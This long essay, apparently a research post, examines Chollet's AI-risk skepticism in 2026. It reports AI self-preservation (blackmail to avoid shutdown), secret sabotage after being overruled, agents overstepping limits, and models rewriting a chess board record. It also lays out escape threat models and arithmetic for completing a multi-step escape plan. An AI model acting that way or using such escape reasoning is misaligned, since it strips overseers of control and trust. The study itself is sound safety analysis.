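The remaining items on the list are goals and values. Users normally supply the task but rarely spell out everything they want, so the agent has to fill in the rest. This weakens a possible defence of Chollet, that an agent working on someone else's task has no goals of its own. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from Chollet's foundation ARC Prize, lists goal-setting among the four components of "agentic intelligence" that the benchmark's games measure. Working out the aim of a game is far from having one's own values, and the model has already been told to win. Still, it is hard to maintain that intelligence is unrelated to setting goals when the benchmark for it includes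 goal-setting.

Training may also produce aims that nobody chose, even though developers engineer the rewards. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that current training methods produce models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

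The same lectures give Chollet some support. In Christiano's analysis, the break-in at Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Both men thus treat goals as decisive, but Christiano thinks ordinary training could produce the missing ones, whereas Chollet thought somebody would have to put them there deliberately. If Christiano is right, "danger must be engineered" is true only in the sense that people can build something dangerous without meaning to.

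### What he has said since

Chollet has changed his mind about timing more visibly than about risk. In the abstract of his invited talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining, the first phase of training on huge amounts of data, had "plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a similar view, more hopeful than the one he gave Carroll. He thought the era of simply enlarging models was over and the field was moving toward systems that adapt to new problems and work out solutions by themselves.

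In March 2026 Chollet went on the podcast Lightcone to discuss his company Ndea, which aims to replace neural networks with compact symbolic programs. The topics listed for the episode, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), include "AGI by 2030?" and "Why Coding Agents Suddenly Work So Well". None of the listed topics is about catastrophe or human control.

The larger change came with GPT-6 Astra that September. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese article based on a report in The Decoder, says that Chollet called progress twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, but it gives neither the old date nor the new one. ARC Prize writes that it had expected the number of actions needed to solve a new game to continue to separate people from AI. With context-management features designed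 by OpenAI, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation called this a step change in capabilities but did not claim that Astra was AGI. Chollet's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The foundation is also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That doesn't contradict the 2017 essay, because Chollet never denied that systems improve themselves, only that the process could accelerate out of control. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier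 estimate. He relies partly on a test with eight tasks from real AI development, on which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by human experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting results but not choosing the problem, so it leaves out much of the ideation that Chollet thought people should keep for themselves. Clark also has a stake in Anthropic, whose model came first. Chollet's skeptical position still has defenders, including the futurist Ramez Naam, who made the case again in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026).

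Chollet does not seem to have publicly revised his risk argument or said what the break-in at Hugging Face means for it, though he has given so many talks and interviews that it is hard to be sure. The press still draws on his older statements. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured his 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years.

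A forecast that AGI will arrive sooner affects Chollet's advice to wait, because he expected people to learn how to handle AGI once they started to have it, and faster progress would leave them less time to learn. It doesn't affect his claim that intelligence supplies no goals, which doesn't depend on when a machine is built.

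## Do skeptics doubt AI's abilities or its motives?

Chollet told Carroll that he didn't fear an AI takeover because nobody was close to building a general intelligence, and because such an intelligence would have no goals of its own. The first reason is a form of capability skepticism, the view that AI systems can't escape or resist human control. The second is a form of goal skepticism, the view that they would have no goals that lead them to do so. Many people hold both views, but neither implies the other. For example, evidence that a system could escape human control doesn't show whether it would want to.

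Researchers who test AI systems call a system's abilities its capability and its motives its propensity. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute, illustrate the difference with shutdown. One system might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing which commands would work. Another might prevent it easily when told to, but never try otherwise.

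### Who holds which doubt?

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and then founded AMI Labs, doubts the abilities of some AI systems and the motives of others. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports. But he called them useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. In a talk covered by Brown University (2026), he said they lack a model of the world that predicts the results of an action, which a system could use for planning.

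LeCun does expect other designs to succeed. Digital Watch Observatory's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he hopes for human-level AI within five to ten years and expects it to be safe because engineers will build guardrails into its objectives. He is therefore reassured about today's systems mainly by their limited abilities, but about future ones by the goals he expects them to have.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable and generalize poorly. In March 2023 he also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He saw weak abilities as part of the danger, because he worried that people would deploy unreliable systems widely and give them access to the world.

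Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun in a 2023 public debate to argue against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for assessing machine cognition. That is a reason to distrust poor scores as well as impressive ones, so her argument gives little support for calling a system safe because it failed a test.

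The philosopher Raphaël Millière dismissed existential risk from AI in 2022 because he thought deep learning was limited in its ability to understand and generalize. Unusually, he also said he would reconsider if models much like those of the time, only larger, reached human level on the hardest benchmarks, including Chollet's ARC puzzles. OpenAI's o3 arguably met part of that condition two and a half years later, though OpenAI had trained it in a new way as well as on a larger scale.

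Yoshua Bengio does not rely on doubts about AI's abilities or its motives. As early as 2019, he wrote that he could not rule out future AI systems that would foil people's attempts to give them harmless objectives.

| | Trusts that AI would have no aim of escaping | Does not rely on AI's lack of such aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts that AI is able to escape** | Chollet (in 2024) | LeCun on language models, Marcus, Mitchell, Millière |
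| **Does not rely on AI's lack of ability** | LeCun on future systems | Bengio |

The table sorts people by the reasons they give, and some may hold views they haven't stated. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't fit the table well because they focus on how much power people give an AI system rather than how intelligent it is.

### What would prove each of them wrong?

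Researchers could refute capability skepticism by showing that a system can break out of a realistically defended environment and stay out when told to. That result would not show what the system does unprompted. To refute goal skepticism, they would need to find systems that repeatedly act against human control without being asked or steered to do so. Those attempts would count even if they were clumsy and always failed, so a capability skeptic could accept the evidence without changing their view.

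A skeptic who loses one argument can therefore still rely on the other, but with less confidence that the system is safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system could escape and a 10% chance that a system able to escape would try. The chance that it both could and would is 1%. If a demonstration then proves that it could, the chance rises to 10%, and the skeptic's remaining confidence depends entirely on the system's aims.

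That calculation treats the second figure as fixed, although more capable systems might be either more or less inclined to resist control. Summerfield and colleagues write that nobody knows how capability and this inclination are related, and that researchers should test them separately.

### The coffee robot

The main argument against goal skepticism is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and to gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. This is known as instrumental convergence. For example, a program told to make as much money as possible on the stock market has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't make money once it is off.

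LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed on Facebook among several prominent researchers. Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan for getting the coffee is to press the button, and it needs no hatred or survival instinct to choose that plan.

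Russell called this a simple mathematical observation. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1, and *p* is the probability that the person switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot's expected value is 1 − *p* if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does, so it presses whenever *p* is greater than zero.

The skeptics' replies add two quantities. Let *q* be the probability that pressing the button backfires and the robot never delivers the coffee, and let *c* be a penalty that the designers attach to harming people. Pressing is now worth 1 − *q* − *c*, so the robot presses only if

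*p* > *q* + *c*

Zador's reply was about *q*. He wrote that killing people is risky for the robot unless it is omnipotent, because people may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun's reply was mostly about *c*. He thought people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would hardly be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards, just as carmakers don't leave out the brakes. If *p* is 1%, a penalty worth one-fiftieth of a cup of coffee would stop the robot.

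But a penalty for harming people doesn't discourage the robot from blocking access to its off switch in ways that harm no one. It could lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, and still deliver the coffee. Zador himself suggested that an omnipotent robot could put a forcefield around the switch instead of killing anybody. Russell answered that they were also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

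LeCun expected designers to correct the objective when problems appeared, not to anticipate every problem. Facebook had made such a correction when it stopped maximizing clicks. Russell thought the example proved his own point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun concluded that they probably disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective nobody could change. Bengio worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave people less time to react.

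LeCun also said that the robot's interest in survival ends when it has delivered the coffee. That reasoning applies to errands, but not to making money or running a company, which are never finished.

### Does the argument need a single-minded machine?

The only objective of Russell's robot is to get coffee, and it always finds the best plan for doing so. LeCun objected that AI systems in 2019 were nothing like this, because developers trained them in advance to optimize an objective and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to it. The formal argument for instrumental convergence has a similar limitation. It concerns what would work best on average over all theoretically possible objectives, and training a model on human writing does not select one of these at random.

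This is a good reply to the claim that every capable system will seek power. It is weaker against the claim that some will, because an agent only needs to find a useful intermediate step, and agents already do that without being told to. An agent asked to fix a program may download a software library that nobody mentioned. Some of the steps agents take are improper. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models played chess against the powerful program Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%, although neither model is Russell's perfect optimizer.

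### The blackmail experiment

The best-known evidence against goal skepticism is probably Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which had models play an AI assistant pursuing an objective for a fictional company. The assistant learned from an email that an employee who stood in its way was having an affair. Models from several developers used the affair to blackmail the employee, in some cases to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios in the study involved corporate espionage and murder.

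Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario was contrived. The researchers who designed it say it ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Its results therefore reveal little about how often models would do such things in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor, whose willingness to lock up dissidents on stage does not predict how he behaves at home. They also think menacing stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. For example, a model told both to finish its work and to shut down may waver between the two instructions, much as it might if told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better.

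In a remark Willison quotes, a member of Anthropic's alignment team more or less conceded that the drama was intentional, saying the purpose was "to have something to describe to policymakers". That doesn't make the result false, because a contrived scenario can refute the claim that a model would never do something, though it can't show how often the model would do it. The comparison with an actor also has a limit, because an agent that plays a saboteur while connected to real tools deletes real files.

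In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures of this kind. In one scenario, the agent worked on a fictional research project at an AI company. According to the project's records, it had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and its colleagues had overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and openly interfered in 8 more. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one run. The other ten models never interfered secretly in their 200 runs, although they sometimes interfered openly.

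Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini and one of Anthropic's models. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The agent's objection came from the script, so a goal skeptic can fairly say the researchers supplied the motive. But they supplied the same motive to the ten models that never hid anything, so the script can't be the whole explanation. Training evidently affects how a model responds to the motive it is given.

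### Overstepping on somebody else's behalf

Summerfield and colleagues think that a capable model without harmful tendencies poses a risk "of a different order", because people can tell a compliant model what to do. That works only while the model still has their instructions. Agents on long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software running the agent often replaces the older text with a summary. The summary tends to keep the goal and the progress so far, but it can easily omit a prohibition.

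Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested what happens then. They gave five models ordinary office tasks in a simulated environment, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release. Each task came with a rule about what the agent must not do, and the agent could always end the task without breaking the rule. The researchers varied whether the task was urgent, whether a summary had left out the rule, and whether the agent had access to a tool whose use would break the rule. Each model did six tasks under all eight combinations of these conditions, five times each, for a total of 1,200 runs across the five models.

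They counted a run as loss of control if the agent took an action its operator had not authorized, the action changed something, and nothing prevented the change. In the terms of Bengio and colleagues, these are unauthorized actions and fall well short of loss of control. Each cell of the table combines 300 runs:

| | No rule-breaking tool | Rule-breaking tool available |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule still in view** | 0% | 9.3% |
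| **Rule missing from the summary** | 0% | 55% |

The zeros are unsurprising, since an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have. When the tool was available, the rate was 9.3% with the rule and 55% without it, which is the informative comparison. Urgency mattered much less than the rule. It raised the overall rate from 14.5% to 17.7%, and the rate with the tool but no rule from 49.3% to 60.7%.

Ying and colleagues then tried ten other tasks with all three factors present, and the agents broke the rule in 62% of 250 runs. They never broke it when they could still see it. In one of these tasks, the operator asked the agent for a plan to restore an earlier version of a failing online service, but told it not to carry out the plan and to wait for the person in charge. The agent asked for approval when it had a summary that kept these instructions, but restored the earlier version itself when the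 summary omitted them.

As a goal skeptic might point out, these agents did nothing sinister, because they no longer had the rule. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can exceed its authority while pursuing only the aim its operator gave it. Across the ten tasks, the most careful model overstepped in 30% of runs and the least careful in 92%. In a task about abusive online accounts, one model asked for permission to suspend them even though the summary had dropped the prohibition, while another suspended them at once.

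The 9.3% is more troubling, because those agents still had the rule. The published counts imply that all 28 of these runs came from a single task. Each task had only 50 runs in which the rule was missing and the tool was available, but this one produced 78 violations, so at least 28 must have happened with the rule present. The task required the agent to recover a missing file using only its own group's resources, and to report that it was blocked if that failed. GPT-5.6 Luna went outside the group's resources in 8 of its 10 runs with the rule, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 did so in all 10 of theirs, and the other two models never did.

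Ying and colleagues conclude that models break rules because they lose track of them. That explanation fits their other tasks but not this one, where the permitted methods had run out and three of the five models usually carried on anyway. Nothing in the task threatened the agent or gave it an interest of its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently also just trying to do well on an evaluation.

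### How the two doubts interact

Ability and motive are harder to separate in practice than in the table of skeptics. In the inequality for the coffee robot, *q* is the chance that pressing the button backfires. For a weak robot, *q* is high because it would probably lose a conflict with people, so it has a good reason not to press the button. As the robot becomes more capable, *q* falls, and at some point pressing the button becomes the better plan, even though the robot's objective has not changed. Good behaviour from weak systems is therefore limited evidence that strong ones will behave well.

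This assumes the robot knows its own chances. A poor planner might put *q* near zero when it is really 90%, press the button and most likely fail. In a more ordinary case, an agent that wrongly concludes it has copied a database correctly may delete the only backup. Poor abilities can make a system safer, because it can't carry out a long plan, but also more dangerous, because it misjudges which steps are safe or permitted.

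For loss of control in the full sense, misjudgment by an AI system probably helps the defenders, because a system that overestimates itself is likely to act too early and be caught, and people can learn from the attempt. How reassuring this is depends on how much intelligence it takes to do lasting damage. LeCun wrote in 2019 that a virus "is infinitely less intelligent than you, but it can still kill you". He meant that simple means could defeat even a superintelligent machine, but people are vulnerable to simple things too.

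## Do AI systems still fail at unfamiliar problems?

Premise 1, that current AI systems lack fluid intelligence, looked well supported in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people could finish without instructions, had just come out, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that no leading model scored even 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

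The July scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the September scores from ARC Prize, and the November score from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
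| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | by July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, harness not reported | 100% |

The March figure has been revised. At launch, the best score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The foundation later raised the Opus score to 0.50%. A change in the human standard probably explains much of the increase. According to The Decoder, the foundation first compared models with the second-best of ten players but now uses the median, which is easier to match. Because the score squares the ratio of human to AI actions, a 41% increase in the human action count is enough to double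 it.

Both revisions matter little compared with the later rise in scores. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize still gave GPT-5.5 only 0.43%, and its successor scored 7.8% about three months later. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), scored 100%, but this may be a gain of only a tenth of a percentage point if ARC Prize used the Provider Adapter again.

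### One model, two scores

With the Standard harness, Astra loses all its reasoning between moves except the notes it selects to keep. If it fails, it may be bad at solving the problem, or it may just have kept poor notes.

The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves in a form that outsiders can't read. When the record gets too long, the software condenses it (developers call this compaction). ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before it acted. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it was above 98% at every setting from medium up. More reasoning on each move evidently makes up for some of the lost memory, but far from all of it.

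OpenAI had complained about this loss of memory in July. It was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, because OpenAI said the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level in the official test. Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's overall score with these settings as 38.3%. That is nearly five times the official result, but OpenAI claims in its title that scores tripled, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

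The July result also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's analysis of Sol, which Alberto Romero discusses in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found that the model almost always figured out how a game worked but could not combine what it had learned into a long plan. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, which may partly explain what looks like a limit on its reasoning.

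However, harnesses can help in very different ways. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written special software, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The programmers had solved the first game for it. Tycho, a system by Jens Lehmann and two colleagues, is a less clear case. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 100% on the public games in July, a result its developers reported themselves. Its software can have a second program build a working model of the game, and the system then tests that model by trying to prove it wrong. The software supplies a way to investigate games but no solutions to them.

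Chollet would exclude harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if the testers report the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter seems to meet that standard, since it only gives Astra access to its own earlier thinking.

OpenAI's number depended on the harness, but the model worked out the games, although a headline in The Next Web credited the number to "a harness, not the model". The gap of about 37 points suggests that Astra can work out most of the games but often loses track of what it has learned when it has only its notes.

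The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies' models, because the others were tested with the same software. The 99.9% score is more informative about what an agent can do, because an agent always has a harness and OpenAI sells these memory features to its customers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use the adapter. The objection is fair as a criticism of the ranking, but premise 1 is about whether any current system has the ability.

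Critics have also questioned how OpenAI chose the score it reported. A draft of the announcement gave 98.6%, but the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both scores, the lower at the maximum effort setting and the higher two settings below it, so OpenAI apparently reported the best of several runs. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University attributed the change to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with small changes to get the highest possible score. The choice of setting changed the score by only 1.3 percentage points.

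### What Astra did in the games

The best evidence for fluid intelligence is how Astra played. ARC Prize found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the position and plan ahead. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post describing one game, in which Astra noted the direction of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, then matched each possible operation to the exact controls that produced it. In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 had similarly translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections.

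A player with such a model of the game can test a plan mentally and use fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on nearly every level, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to Live Science. The scoring rule caps the score for each level, so most of that lead doesn't show in the results. Without the cap, a player who needed half as many actions as people would score 400%.

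A system that wins by blind trial and error would look very different. Anyone who cited the early 2026 scores as proof that AI lacked fluid intelligence should give the later scores similar weight.

People still solve the games far more cheaply. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for a 90-minute session would cost $0.006, while Astra's best run cost about $19,000. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses the price of a commercial service for Astra but only the cost of energy for the brain. It also has little bearing on fluid intelligence, since Chollet's formula doesn't include monetary cost.

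### Had the models practised?

A skeptic can make a stronger objection about prior knowledge. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar games, the model starts each new one with more of the solution, so by Chollet's measure the same performance indicates less intelligence.

Opus 5 shows signs of practice on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, and The Decoder suggests the company may have trained it on such puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two rival models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

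Two of Ning's observations are more informative than the total. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognized the type of puzzle or guessed. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on that genre of game, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

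Specialized training can produce high scores on the older puzzles without producing general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network trained only on ARC data, with 75 million adjustable weights, which is very small by current standards. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks and scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-1, training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip.

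It is uncertain how far this explains Astra's results. The test games were private and unlike the public ones, so memorized solutions would have been of little use. Training could still have taught Astra how to explore a game, what goals games tend to have and how to record their rules. But the people in the human tests also had prior experience, and many had presumably played video games for years. If broad experience of games counts against Astra's performance, it should count against theirs too. It is fairer to ask how different a problem can become before that experience stops helping. Witness suggests that, for Opus 5, the problem did not have to be very different.

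### Outside the games

ARC Prize accepts that its games test a narrow kind of novelty. The games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", and their mechanics are deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same result. Each game also has a fixed way to win. An agent doing real work may face a colleague who changes her mind, a website whose behavior changes from day to day, or a task with no clear criteria for completion.

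Gary Marcus, who has promoted symbolic world models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated when Astra turned out to build them. He called the system impressive but wrote that the robustness of this ability "is THE key question". He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to run into "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. Marcus published the post on launch day and labelled it very tentative, so his prediction needs evidence from elsewhere.

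Some evidence that AI systems still fail at unfamiliar problems comes from tests of their ability to do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering and carried out experiments, but the researchers behind that work rejected both of the resulting papers. Another attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

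That result supports Marcus, but two papers are a very small sample. Also, Opus 4.8 scored just 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and Sol 7.8%, so their failures can't show whether Astra's better handling of unfamiliar games would carry over to research.

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which nine newer models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. The testers then gave the models unfamiliar scenes by changing the room layout and the lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

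Much of the trouble was with grasping, which may depend more on finger control than on understanding the scene. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, and in all 10 after Robocurve improved that software without changing the model. As with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, the poor performance was partly due to the setup around the model.

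Results on more ordinary work are mixed. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's official ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times as high. Either the improvement was narrower than the ARC-AGI-3 score suggests, or the index barely measures what improved. After the November release, TecStudio relayed complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra interrupted long tasks with strange questions and repeated steps in loops.

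The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. The games don't test this. A player who guesses the wrong goal soon finds out because the level doesn't end, whereas an agent that misreads its instructions may get no signal until a person looks at the work. But models also misread requests for familiar work, so the complaint is more about judgment than novelty.

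### How much of premise 1 survives?

Premise 1 is very probably false as an absolute claim. Astra would lack fluid intelligence entirely only if its training had supplied the methods for nearly all the private games. No published evidence shows that it did, and Astra's step-by-step discovery of the rules suggests otherwise. There is also evidence from mathematics. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a claim about networks that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Sol no doubt used known techniques, but it could not have learned the proof from its training.

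The same model scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people finish. So problems can't really be ranked on a single scale of novelty, with a point beyond which a system fails. A model may solve unfamiliar problems in one field and fail in another that people find much easier, and the difference may depend on what it can remember between steps.

A defender can save the premise that AI systems lack fluid intelligence by defining fluid intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra can do this, and current systems still can't. But the second premise must then use the same definition, so it becomes the claim that a system can escape human control only if it can learn anything people can, just as efficiently. That is much harder to believe than the claim that an escaping system would meet a few surprises.

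The best-supported version of the claim is that current systems are less dependable than capable people when goals are vague, feedback is slow or missing, and the situation keeps changing. Even this may not hold for long. Systems took more than five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, at most 16 months to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months to go from under 1% to nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3. Romero reports that the foundation is already working on ARC-AGI-4. If scores fall back toward zero on the new benchmark, that will reveal another kind of novelty that defeats AI systems, but it would hold back an escaping system only if the system had to face that kind.

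## Could familiar skills and persistence be enough?

The argument's second premise is that a system needs fluid intelligence to escape human control and stay out of it. Threat modelers, however, think an agent could get a long way toward escaping by doing ordinary technical work competently and trying again when something failed, rather than by inventing clever moves for situations it has never met.

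### Where the argument comes from

A leading model has practised an enormous range of skills in training, though outsiders can't measure how wide that range is. Much of what an escaping system would have to do, such as setting up a server or earning money online, also comes up in ordinary work. When the system meets something unfamiliar, it can keep trying, because it doesn't get tired or discouraged. Whoever holds the weights can also run many copies that make attempts at the same time.

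Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) did early work on this at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI agents. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* defined an ability called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it if it can make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and notice when a strategy fails and switch to another. They did not require the system to steal its own weights, because somebody else might leak or steal them. They warned that once a system can do all this, it becomes much harder to say what it could not do, because one has to allow for "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies".

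Many of the 12 tasks in their test were the sort of thing a junior engineer does, such as installing an open-source language model on a rented server or writing a script that restarts a program whenever the computer restarts. The agents of 2023 completed only the easiest tasks. In a harder one, an agent had to research a particular student. It delegated the research without mentioning the student's university and got results about someone else with the same name. That mistake had little to do with novelty, and a more careful agent with no more fluid intelligence would have avoided it.

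The argument from numbers is best known from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AI systems would not need to be cleverer than people to overpower them, because there could be so many of them. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for one year, a number he compared to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

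Karnofsky deliberately left aside why the copies would turn against people. His figure is also for a hypothetical system of around 2036 running on its developer's computers. An escaped system would have to find other computers, and he suggested that it might recruit people to rent servers for it.

Neither text says that familiar skills are enough by themselves. Karnofsky gives his systems "human-like research and planning abilities", and Kinniment and colleagues include the ability to switch strategies in their definition. Both require the abilities of a competent person, which fall short of genius but go beyond a store of memorized routines. It is still an open question how well a system must handle unfamiliar tasks if it can retry without limit.

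### A plan with 40 steps

Suppose an agent has to complete 40 steps in order. It has done work like 36 of them many times and has a 95% chance of succeeding at each one per try. The other four are unfamiliar, and it has only a 10% chance per try at each. These numbers are made up for illustration.

If the agent gets one try at each step, its chance of completing the plan is

0.95³⁶ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.000016, or about 0.0016%

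Even the familiar steps are a problem, because 36 of them in a row succeed only 16% of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this kind of compounding fitted METR's data on software tasks well. Under this pattern, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord thought this suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

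Now suppose the agent can try each step up to 20 times, with no penalty for failed tries. The chance that at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance per try. The familiar steps become practically certain. An unfamiliar step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and all four succeed with probability 0.88⁴, or about 60%. The agent will probably complete the plan, even though each try at an unfamiliar step still fails nine times out of ten.

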